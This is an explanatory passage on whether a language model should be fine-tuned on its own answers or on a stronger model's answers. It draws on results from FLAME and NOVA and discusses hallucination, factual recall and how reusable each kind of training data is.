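The case for training a model on its own answers is strongest when it must answer factual questions from memory and a false answer is worse than none. In several other situations, training on a stronger model's answers is likely to be better.

The case for using better answers is clearest when the data should teach something other than recall. A better solution to a programming problem or a kinder reply to a worried patient can be valuable even if the student could not have written it. FLAME keeps human answers for stories and advice, and NOVA's results show how much a student can lose when a developer selects data for familiarity alone. Si and colleagues also tested a version of FLAME's DPO stage that used only accuracy pairs. The student became more precise on biographies, but its MT-Bench score fell from 64.3 to 56.2.

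A stronger generator is also preferable if the student's own answers are too poor to use. A small model that misreads its source or can't finish a proof will produce few examples worth keeping, however carefully the developer filters them. The stronger model can sometimes edit the student's answers instead, as GPT-4o did for the television manual. It should correct or remove claims without adding facts from its own memory, because adding them would turn self-training back into distillation.

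A student model's own answers can't teach it new facts. The developer can instead train it on accurate outside text while protecting what it already knows, for example with Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation penalty, or give it documents to consult when it answers. Documents are easier to update when a price or a law changes.

The choice may matter less for a student whose knowledge nearly matches its generator's, since fewer of the generator's claims will be unfamiliar. That could apply to many of today's large models, but the largest student in these experiments had 70 billion parameters, and the biography results for self-training come from models released in 2023 and early 2024. Before training a newer model, a developer can test this with little effort by asking the model about a sample of the claims in the stronger generator's answers.

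Self-training data is also harder to reuse. A stronger model's answers can train any number of students, but an answer chosen because it matches what one student has already learned may contain facts that another hasn't. Each new student therefore needs data that it generated or that was selected for it, and NOVA needs several answers to every instruction just to select the examples.
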